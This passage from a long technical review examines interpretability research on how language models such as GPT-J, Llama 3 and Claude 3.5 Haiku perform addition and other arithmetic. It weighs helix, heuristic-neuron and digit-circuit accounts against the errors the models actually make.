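$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which multiplies parts of one operand's code by parts of the other's. They suspect that GPT-J's MLPs use identities of this kind, but they could not isolate the calculation. Other routes are possible, since researchers have found small transformers that do modular addition with a different method, nicknamed the Pizza algorithm.

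The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1-8B. Its operands fit a helix well, but in a blog post accompanying the paper, Subhash Kantamneni says the helix for $a+b$ fits considerably worse. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may also use other methods. They point to its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream, and to Nikankin and colleagues' earlier finding that some neurons in Llama3-8B behave differently from GPT-J's.

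*Arithmetic in the Wild* offers a partial answer to both problems. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1-8B work in groups, one for each period. If the question is what time it will be four hours after 18:00, each neuron in a group adds an arrow to that period's dial, and the arrows together point to the angle for 22. Each neuron is gated, so it can multiply its two readings. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from one operand and the second mainly from the other, which would supply the products that the identity needs. On plain sums like "18+4=", however, both readings respond to both operands, so the exact calculation remains unclear. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula omits two of the periods, 20 and 50, which may be one reason why it fits Llama's answers less well.

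### What GPT-J gets wrong

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that when GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is a number more than half the time. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% are exactly ten too low and 27.9% are exactly ten too high.

Of GPT-J's wrong numeric answers, 73.6% are off by exactly ten. If wrong numbers make up just over half of the 1,950 failures, these errors are only about 37% of all failures, and in nearly half the model wrote something other than a number. The helix account doesn't explain those non-numeric answers, which may have more to do with the prompt, "Output ONLY a number", than with arithmetic.

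Zhou and colleagues had already found, under a different prompt, that the great majority of GPT-J's errors were multiples of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations for this pattern. GPT-J might fail to carry when it builds the helix for $a+b$, or it might build the helix correctly and then misread it.

### The carry test

If missed carries caused the answers that are ten too low, those answers should come from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a chi-squared test to check whether answers that were ten too low occurred more often than chance would explain when the units digits added up to more than 10. They found no significant link at the usual 5% threshold and concluded that this falsified the carry explanation.

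A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that there were too few cases to detect one. The paper doesn't give the number of errors or the p-value, but we can estimate what the test could have detected. More than half of 1,950 is at least 976 wrong numbers, and 45.7% of 976 is about 446 answers that were ten too low. Among all 10,000 sums, exactly 45% have units digits that add up to 10 or more. If a missed carry caused every answer that was ten too low, that share would be 100% among those answers, and a test with 446 cases would detect the difference.

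Missed carries might instead have caused only some of these answers, with the rest spread evenly over all sums. A test comparing 446 cases with the other 530 or so wrong numbers has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points. Missed carries would produce a difference that large if they caused about 16% of the answers that were ten too low. So the test is good evidence that missed carries aren't the main cause, but they could still cause a tenth of these errors.

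Two details weaken the test a little. The prediction was about units digits that add up to 10 or more, while the test, as described, used more than 10. If that description is accurate, the test counted sums whose units digits add up to exactly 10, a fifth of all sums that carry, as sums without a carry. Missed carries would then have to cause about 20% of the errors, not 16%, for the test to have the same chance of detecting them. Also, if the test compared answers that were ten too low with GPT-J's other wrong answers, it would miss a general difficulty with carrying that raised every kind of error. Detecting that would require comparing the wrong answers with the right ones.

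A more basic problem with the argument is that the Clock algorithm never carries, as the dials for 36 + 59 show, so we wouldn't expect it to miss a carry. The result fits the helix account and counts against the idea that GPT-J adds digit by digit and forgets to carry, but it doesn't show that GPT-J builds the helix correctly. On the period-100 dial, neighboring tens are 36° apart. If the combined angle came out more than 18° short, the nearest number with the right last digit would be ten too low, whether or not the units carried. The chi-squared test can't detect this kind of fault in building the helix.

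The blog post presents the faulty read-out as a hypothesis, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only sums that GPT-J got right. A direct test would be to read the $a+b$ helix at layer 18 on sums that GPT-J gets wrong. If the helix encodes 95 when the model answers 85, the fault is in the read-out. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they looked for the correct internal sum behind Llama's wrong answers about months.

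### Does the read-out explain the errors of ten?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the read-out by applying the logit lens to each of the 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits. The neurons raised and lowered the logits of the possible answers in regular cycles, and a neuron that reads mainly one period from the helix often affected the logits with that same period. Because the individual patterns were too complicated to describe with simple waves, Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined GPT-J's final logits for all the answers from 0 to 198. After they subtracted a straight line from each curve of logits, the most common dominant period was 10. A model with such logits gives high scores to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer, so these are the most likely mistakes.

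Part of this is true by definition. Whenever GPT-J answers 85 instead of 95, the logit for 85 is the higher of the two, so high logits at a distance of ten among the failures only restate the errors. But about four fifths of the curves come from sums that GPT-J got right. If the numbers ten away also have the highest logits after the correct answer in those sums, we can learn something about the errors from the correct answers. We could test this properly by measuring the period on correct sums only, using it to predict the runner-up for each remaining sum, and comparing those predictions with the errors.

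Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't split the sums this way or test the explanation on new ones. They analyzed logits and errors from the same 10,000 sums. Pythia-6.9B would have been a convenient second case, since it got 2,280 of these sums wrong and they had already fitted helices to it, but their error analysis covers only GPT-J. The explanation is therefore post hoc, although it rests on measurements of the model as well as on the mistakes. Like the cosine example in the Fourier account, it addresses only the size of the errors, and for every sum it gives competing answers at the same distances from the correct one.

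### Does the slope say where the errors are?

A period of 10 favors answers that are ten too high as much as answers that are ten too low, so on its own it doesn't explain why GPT-J's answers are more often too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the logits for each sum and found that it almost always sloped downwards. They interpreted this as a bias towards smaller answers, and said the bias also explains why GPT-J usually makes its mistakes on larger operands.

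The first of these claims makes sense. Suppose the logits consist of a repeating pattern plus a line that falls by $\beta$ with each step up in the answer. Relative to the right answer's logit, the line then raises the logit of the number ten below by $10\beta$ and lowers the logit of the number ten above by $10\beta$. So errors should more often be too low, and they are. This can only be a tendency, though, because more than a quarter of the wrong numbers are ten too high despite the slope.

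The second claim doesn't follow. The advantage of $10\beta$ is the same for 12 + 13 as for 92 + 93, so a constant slope doesn't explain why sums with large operands fail more often. The only exceptions are the 55 sums with answers below 10, where an answer ten lower would be negative. The slope could explain where the errors occur only if it got steeper as the operands grew, and Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report whether it does.

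If the logits are highest around the right answer and fall away on both sides, a line fitted across all the answers from 0 to 198 will slope down when the right answer is small and up when it is large. A general bias toward small answers could make nearly all the slopes negative, but the smallest sums would still have the steepest slopes. Using steepness to flag likely failures could well flag the sums that are easiest for GPT-J instead.

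The researchers fitted the line to the logits, so they didn't tune it to match where the errors were. But they had already mapped GPT-J's accuracy for every pair of operands, and they offered the slope as a reason for what the map showed. A rule such as "flag the largest operands" would use the same observation without any knowledge of helices.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark did derive an error rate from a mechanism, by testing how well GPT-J could add with the ruler alone. They fitted a line to the codes for 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.997$, where 1 is perfect). They then added the operands' positions on the line and checked whether the nearest number was the right sum. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Tiny deviations from the line were enough to make the sum wrong,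 and they suggest this is why models use dials at all.

The same calculation with the full helix could predict which sums fail. Each operand's actual code deviates a little from the formula, and the deviations add up. For example, if GPT-J stored both 36 and 59 at 10° less than their proper angles on the period-100 dial, the total would be 20° short, and the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of the correct 95. Repeating this for all 10,000 pairs would give a list of doubtful sums, with a wrong answer for each, before anyone looked at the model's output. Kantamneni and Tegmark had the fitted helices needed to make such a list, but didn't make one.

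### Months, and what goes wrong after December

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1-8B answers questions about months by moving around a circle of twelve. This would be a natural method, since earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle. Using only questions that Llama answered correctly, they looked for small sets of directions in the residual stream that carry the month, the number of months to add, and the result. They then copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, and Llama tended to answer February. This supports a two-step method in which Llama adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month.

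This has a consequence for errors. On a circle of twelve, four months after November is no harder than four months after January. With base-10 addition, the November question needs an extra step, because 11 + 4 = 15 has to become March. Llama's accuracy on the 288 month questions, with counts worked out from the reported percentages, looks like this:

| Sum before conversion | Questions | Right | Wrong answers |
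|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or less | 66 | 100% | 0 |
| 13 to 24 | 144 | 68.1% | 46 |
| 25 to 36 | 78 | 30.8% | 54 |

The pattern for hours is similar. Llama gets 100% right when the clock doesn't pass midnight and 60.6% when it does. Feucht and colleagues use these figures as evidence that Llama does not simply rotate around the circle, so here the location of the errors helped distinguish between two mechanisms. They didn't present the error pattern as a prediction made before running the model.

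Predicting failure on every question that goes past December would catch all 100 failures, but only 45% of the 222 flagged questions fail. Flagging only sums above 24 raises that share to 69% but misses 46 failures. Both rules are easy to think of without looking inside the model, since passing December is an obvious complication.

Feucht and colleagues noticed that Llama's wrong answers for large sums are also regular, often falling on months at a fixed distance from the right one. They don't derive that distance from the mechanism, and they leave the conversion from sums to months for future work. Most of the errors seem to arise in that conversion. When they inserted sums from ordinary addition prompts into month questions, accuracy fell as the sums grew, closely matching the errors in normal runs.

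The paper's evidence on errors in the addition itself comes from switching neurons off. Two of the 28 neurons handle parity. Without them, Llama shifted probability from the right month to its neighbors, as we'd expect if the period-2 dial stopped working. On ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100, switching off all 28 cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP instead cut it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

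This last result could connect operand size to a part of the mechanism, which the slope in GPT-J's logits doesn't do. Feucht and colleagues suggest that their set of 28 neurons leaves out some with long periods, and that large sums depend on these most. But they inferred the missing neurons from the errors. Predicting errors would require finding those neurons first, measuring how reliably they work for each pair of operands, and then saying which sums an intact Llama will get wrong.

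## What does the bag-of-heuristics account say about which sums fail?

Predicting an addition error from individual neurons requires knowing which neurons matter for a given sum and how reliably each responds to it. Nikankin and colleagues collected much of this information for Llama3-8B. They concluded that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. The bag is a large collection of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern. They also compared prompts the model got right with prompts it got wrong to find out why this method sometimes fails.

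The prompts consist of two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign, as in "226-68=", with division rounded down to a whole number. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications.

### Narrowing the model down to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. They ran a prompt with answer $r$, such as "226-68=", and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on a prompt with a different answer $r'$, such as "21+17=". They scored the effect as

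$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for an answer before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. The score is high if the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely. Few attention heads had a high score. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty.

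They then checked this circuit by setting everything outside it to its average output. Let $NL$ be the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component averaged out. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96, the figure behind the 96% of performance mentioned earlier. Faithfulness isn't accuracy, though. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong answer has 25, $NL$ is still 0.96, but the model gives the wrong answer.

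A probe could accurately read the right answer only at the last token, from layer 16 on, so the researchers looked for the computation in the MLPs of those layers. They patched the neurons there one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages.

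A small set of neurons can be enough because an MLP's output is a sum $\sum_n h_n v_n$, where $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on the current prompt and $v_n$ is a fixed vector. A neuron with nearly the same activation on every arithmetic prompt adds nearly the same vector each time, so replacing its activation with the average changes little. Only neurons whose activation varies with the numbers can help the model choose 158 over 157.

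### From 226 − 68 to 158

Several of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe show what happens to this prompt.

| Neuron | Responds to | On "226-68=" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, no. 7101 | Numbers above 100 | Active at 226 |
| Layer 0, no. 8969 | Numbers ending in 8 | Active at 68 |
| Layer 24, no. 12439 | Differences from 150 to 180 | Active, raises the logits of 150 to 180 |
| Layer 29, no. 1647 | Differences divisible by 8 | Pattern doesn't fit |
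| Layer 30, no. 8806 | Two equal operands | Pattern doesn't fit |

Neurons in layer 0 add facts about each number to that number's token. Three attention heads then copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand to the equals sign, where later neurons combine them. Nikankin and colleagues call neuron 12439 in layer 24 a direct heuristic because it responds to both operands and promotes the matching answers. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, and its output is mostly useful to later neurons.

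A single range neuron favors all 31 numbers from 150 to 180. Suppose that other neurons promote results ending in 8, which fits 158, 168 and 178, and others promote results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns. The second and third groups are invented for this example, but the researchers found neurons of both types. Each neuron adds to the logits of the answers it favors without ruling out the others, and 158 has the highest total. Numbers such as 168, which fit most of the same patterns, come closest to that total, and the model could output one of them if a few of the neurons that should favor 158 respond too weakly.

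### What counts as a heuristic?

Nikankin and colleagues looked through the activation patterns by hand and defined five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | First operand is even |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result fits a three-digit template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
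| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | 68 − 68 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

To classify neurons, "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" measures each one's activation for every pair of operands. For direct heuristics, it multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the right answer. To test a neuron against a heuristic that $k$ prompts fit, it takes the $k$ prompts with the highest values and calculates what share of them fit the heuristic. A share of at least 0.6 counts as a match, and a neuron can match several heuristics. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator (200 in each of 16 layers) implement at least one heuristic.

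A match only loosely describes what a neuron does. Half of all first operands are even, so a neuron with no preference for even numbers would score about 0.5 on "first operand is even". A neuron can also score 0.6 when up to 40% of the prompts that fit its heuristic are not among the prompts that activate it most strongly. These missing prompts matter as much as the label for predicting errors, because on them the neuron fails to do what its label suggests.

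### Switching heuristics off

In the first of two ablation experiments, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, for example every neuron for even first operands. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and usually fell less on the others. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to all the prompts they should, and because several types of heuristic support each prompt, so the remaining types can make up for the loss of one.

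In the second experiment, they used a single prompt's operands and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested.

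In the second experiment, the researchers did predict where errors would occur. They used the operands, the right answer and a table of labels to pick out neurons whose removal would make the model fail on a particular prompt, and it usually did. Zhou and colleagues had similarly damaged GPT-2-XL and produced errors of the expected size. In both cases the researchers chose what to break, so we can't infer from these experiments which neurons cause the intact model's errors, or on which prompts those errors occur.

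### Fifty failures

Nikankin and colleagues studied the intact model's failures and considered two explanations. A failing prompt might fit the heuristics of too few neurons. Or it might fit enough of them, but those neurons might promote the right answer only weakly, either because they aren't active on a prompt that fits their pattern or because their output vectors give the right answer a low logit.

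They randomly drew 50 prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly. To test the first explanation, that the bag is too small, they counted the neurons whose heuristics fit each prompt. The failing prompts had more of these neurons on average, so the result did not support that explanation.

For the second explanation, they calculated the total support that the heuristic neurons gave the right answer $r$ to a prompt with operands $a$ and $b$. In the notation used above, this is

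$$S(a,b) = \sum_n h_n(a,b)\, v_n[r],$$

where $v_n[r]$ is the logit that neuron $n$'s output vector gives to $r$. Support was slightly higher on average for the prompts that the model got right. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the main reason for failure is poor promotion of the right answer.

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. With 50 prompts in each group, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, so a slight gap could easily be due to chance. The mix of operators, which Nikankin and colleagues don't report, could also matter, because a division may fit a different number of heuristics than an addition does. If they sampled from all the prompts in proportion to how often each operator fails, more than half of the 50 failures would be divisions and only about ten would be additions.

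The measurement also leaves out support for wrong answers. A model fails when another number has a higher logit than the right one, so $S$ can be high on a failing prompt if a wrong answer has even more support. The difference between the two would be more informative. Calculating the same total for every candidate answer would also give a predicted wrong answer for each failing prompt, which could have been compared with the model's actual answer.

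GPT-J would have been a better model for this analysis because it would have provided tens of thousands of failed additions instead of a sample of 50 mixed failures. It got only 23% of additions right on these bare prompts with numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5%, but they added an instruction and used numbers below 100.

### Why the support for an answer is not a forecast

The two explanations differ in whether anyone could use them to predict errors. Once the neurons have labels, we can count the ones that should respond to 226 − 68 using only the operands and the right answer. If failing prompts had fewer such neurons, we could flag doubtful prompts from the table of labels without running the model on them. But failing prompts had more, so flagging the prompts with the fewest would probably find fewer failures than choosing at random. Flagging those with the most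 might work better, but we would be choosing that rule only after seeing the errors, and the account doesn't explain why extra heuristics should make a prompt harder.

Calculating total support requires the activations $h_n(a,b)$, so a table of labels isn't enough. These activations exist only once the model has processed the prompt through its late layers. A little more computation then gives the model's answer, which we can check directly.

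We would also expect the heuristic neurons to give the right answer less support on failing prompts whatever the cause of the failure. These neurons provide much of the right answer's logit, and a prompt fails when that logit isn't high enough. Lower support shows where the shortfall is, but not why it arises for 226 − 68 and not for 227 − 68.

To turn the measurement into an advance prediction, researchers would have to estimate each neuron's activation from the operands. They could fit a formula to its activations on some of the operand pairs, add up the support for each candidate answer on the remaining pairs, and check whether the answer with the most support matches the model's output. Nikankin and colleagues had the activation maps for this but used them only to label the neurons.

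### The same numbers in a different format

Failures are also hard to predict from the operands because a model can get the same calculation right in one format and wrong in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications right as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. At least 543 pairs of numbers therefore gave a right answer in code and a wrong one in symbols, and no rule based only on the operands can predict both results.

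They identified the important neurons separately for each format and found a small set that all three share. They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

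This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the model doesn't fail for lack of heuristics, because the neurons needed in the failed run were already in the model. But the copied activations come from a run where the model had already worked out the right answer, and many of these neurons promote particular results, so we'd expect copying them to transfer the answer. The experiment doesn't identify what went wrong earlier in the failed run. Using it to predict errors would also require running the model on both versions and knowing which one was right.

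The heuristic labels were less stable across formats than the set of neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. The share was higher for addition, at 53.9%, and the labels in any two formats overlapped considerably. A label assigned using bare symbols therefore only roughly indicates what the same neuron does in a word problem.

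### Lookup tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar picture by another method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is built from "features", artificial neurons that are each active on few inputs and are usually easier to interpret than real ones. For a given prompt, they trace which features influence which others, then check these influences by changing the features in the original model. In their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

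One of the two paths for 36 + 59 described earlier makes a rough estimate from features for "something near 36" and "something near 60". The other finds the last digit using a kind of table of one-digit sums. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

They explain why the model needs such a table. Before its threshold, a feature's value is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. If we write $f(x,y)$ for this value,

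$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be above its threshold of zero for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each operand contributes separately to the feature's value, the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total as the values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the feature must also be active for at least one of them. Recognizing a sum therefore takes at least two steps, and lookup features provide the first.

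When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the other number's final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against relying on this kind of numerology.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside plain sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active when the model predicted the end time of a period. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. The feature was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8 because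 9 + 9 does.

The model correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 supply the 9 for the multiplication, but they also push the model towards answering 9. This suggests that the model might sometimes give the intermediate result as its final answer, though Lindsey and colleagues don't check how often it does.

The lookup table implies more clearly than most heuristics which sums should fail. If its entry for 6 and 9 were unreliable, it would affect sums whose two numbers end in 6 and 9, in either order. These are 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and their answers should be roughly the right size but have the wrong last digit. A fault in the rough path should instead leave the last digit correct. The Anthropic researchers studied how Haiku gets 36 + 59 right and how it fails when they interfere with its computation, so they did not test either prediction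 on the model's own mistakes.

### Does the circuit change with longer numbers?

A catalog of heuristics for numbers up to 300 would be of limited use if the model handled longer numbers differently. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, studied this possibility in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They tested 1,000 sums for each of the 64 combinations of operand lengths from one to eight digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but more slowly when one of them had a single digit. It was higher when the longer number came first.

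Based on this pattern, Sun and colleagues divided the sums into three groups: those where both numbers have the same length, those where one number has a single digit, and all others. They then used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered for each combination of lengths. The important heads were generally similar within a group and differed between groups. They interpret this as the model switching algorithms, and suggest that the switching may contribute to its poor performance on some tasks.

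The evidence for a change of algorithm is fairly weak. Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads because they thought MLPs mostly retrieve facts, but in Llama3-8B the MLPs do most of the arithmetic. Gemma 2 also has a separate token for each digit, so when the numbers change length, attention heads have to fetch information from different positions, even if the model then processes it in the same way.

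The study's findings also can't be used to predict individual errors. The researchers chose the three groups after seeing the accuracy figures, and the circuits they found apply to whole groups. One could estimate an error rate from operand length, but the accuracy table alone is enough for that. The findings do give a reason not to assume that heuristics found on short numbers apply to long ones.

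### Are heuristics and the helix the same thing?

Nikankin and colleagues present the bag of heuristics as an alternative to an algorithm. They accept that Fourier features are involved, but only as one part of a more complex mechanism that also includes ranges, digit patterns and rules for special cases. They argue that a proper algorithm would work on every prompt, while Llama3-8B fails on some. They also looked for an earlier algorithm that the heuristics might have replaced during training. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off matched heuristics damaged performance from the first checkpoint they studied, which suggests that the heuristics were always the main method.

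Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for a definite algorithm, the Clock, rather than a loose collection of rules. Their best evidence is that GPT-J lost only about a quarter of its accuracy when a single helix formula replaced the inputs to thousands of its neurons. But they say the Clock could be one of several methods that a model uses together. Imperfect accuracy doesn't settle which account is right, since a model could carry out a sound algorithm with imprecise numbers.

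Many heuristics are what we'd expect if a neuron reads a dial and applies a threshold. For example, a neuron that responds when the position on the period-10 dial is close to 8 detects numbers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues label neuron 2919 in layer 31 "6 in the tens place". The ten numbers it promotes most all end in 63 or 64, and they include 63, 163, 263 and 363, which is a wave with a period of 100.

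Feucht and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the two descriptions can fit the same neurons. Each of their 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1-8B responds to sums in a repeating pattern, as a remainder heuristic would, and writes its output to the dial with the same period. In a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* found heuristic-like neurons, such as one for even results, inside circuits for single digits. This suggests another connection between the accounts, in which the heuristics might be parts of a digit-by-digit method.

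Other neurons are harder to translate into a formula made of a straight line and waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 most strongly promotes the ten numbers from 250 to 259. The formula's value changes by the same amount whenever the number goes up by 100, so it can't be higher at 254 than at both 154 and 354. Adding longer waves would solve this, and Kantamneni and Tegmark never applied their formula to answers above 198. But longer waves wouldn't help with the neuron for differences divisible by 8. The ten numbers it promotes most, including 192, 384, 576 and 768, are all multiples of 16, and none of the formula's waves has a period of 16.

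Ameisen and colleagues describe their work as complementary to the helix account, and some of the features they found resemble Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But they also found important features for numbers that start with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and they say Fourier terms can't describe these features. They think the model uses several intermediate heuristics, and that almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

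The helix and the heuristics seem to be largely two descriptions of the same neurons, though only the heuristics account covers some of them. The model's errors could show how much those extra neurons matter. If all the neurons depend on the same few components of the helix, a badly encoded 59 should cause errors in many sums that contain 59, and failures should form lines on a grid of operand pairs. If each neuron is a separately learned rule with its own gaps, failures should be scattered over the pairs where several rules have gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark mapped GPT-J's accuracy over all pairs of operands, and Nikankin and colleagues mapped the activations of single neurons over such pairs, but neither group used its maps to test these predictions.

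## Would digit-by-digit computation predict different errors?

The helix account treats 347 as a single quantity. People adding on paper treat it as a 3, a 4 and a 7, and a language model might also compute the hundreds, tens and units of an answer separately. One digit could then be wrong while the others were right.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, reached this idea by looking at wrong answers. They had Llama 3 8B solve 5,000 additions of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. At every length from four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made enough mistakes to study only on longer sums, but most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

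Their example is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. They say that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, and argue that a model storing whole values with some noise would do the opposite. But 831 and 834 also differ from 833 in only one digit. If all three digits were equally unreliable, 834 would be as likely as 823. The example therefore requires the extra assumption that the units digit is more reliable than the others, which the periodic accounts already imply.

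### Reading digits from a circle

Levy and Geva then looked for separate digits inside Llama 3 8B, which has one token for each number up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. They fed each model the numbers up to 2,000 and took the residual stream vector $h_x$ at the last token of each number $x$. For each layer and each digit position, they trained a probe $P$ that maps this vector to a point on a circle:

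$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_x \left\| P' h_x - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d(x)}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d(x)}{b}\right) \right\|^2,$$

where $d(x)$ is the digit of $x$ in that position and $b$ is the base. In base 10, the ten digits are 36° apart. The angle of the probe's output gives the digit, and one probe per position gives the whole number.

The probes were trained on 1,800 of the 2,000 numbers and tested on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

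Levy and Geva conclude from this that the models represent digits rather than values. But the comparison is uneven, because neighbors on a circle of 2,000 numbers are only 0.18° apart, so that probe has to be 200 times as precise as one that reads a decimal digit. Kadlčík and colleagues showed that probes combining many periods do much better on number embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues used such probes to recover whole values with more than 90% accuracy in most layers of six models reading ordinary text.

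The digit probes would also work on a helix. On its period-100 circle, each number is at an angle of 3.6° times its value, so 36 is at 129.6°. The probe's target for a tens digit of 3 is 108°. If the probe subtracts 16.2° from every angle, each two-digit number lands within 16.2° of its target, and anything within 18° rounds to the right digit. So a probe could read the tens digit perfectly even if the model had no separate code for tens. A period-1000 circle would give the hundreds digit in the same way.

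To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and reversed the vector along the probe's two directions at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units. About half of the answers were close to the intended one, for example with the right digit changed but off by one. Editing a linear code for the whole value gave exactly the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

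This is evidence that the circles affect the answer, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the probe results. A helix would also turn 375 into 325 or 425, because half a turn of its period-100 component shifts a number by 50. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may represent a number in several redundant ways.

Other evidence suggests that models represent a number's size as well as its digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of numbers are. The replies matched a combination of how many digit edits turn one number into the other and how far apart the numbers are in size. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that models do represent digit structure, but that it is secondary to size. The logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation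 in distance between representations, and the number of digits accounted for 8–15%.

### Circuits for units, tens and hundreds

A model could store digits separately and still add whole numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* tests the addition itself by looking for MLP neurons that each handle one digit position.

The researchers ran 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries. For each column, they grouped the sums by the pair of digits in it, so that 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 are both "7 and 1" in the units. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which divides the variation of its activation between groups by the variation within groups:

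$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}.$$

Here $n_c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the size, mean and variance of group $c$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. A neuron with a high score for the units column responds mainly to the units digits. Neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for that column. In Llama 3 8B, the three circuits together included 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, and at stricter thresholds the circuits hardly overlapped.

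To disturb one circuit, the researchers replaced its activations with those from another sum. For example, Llama answers 347 + 231 with 578. If the units circuit gets its activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573, with only the last digit changed. The table gives the share of 200 pairs of sums in which the answer changed exactly as intended.

| Circuit disturbed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
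|---|---|---|---|
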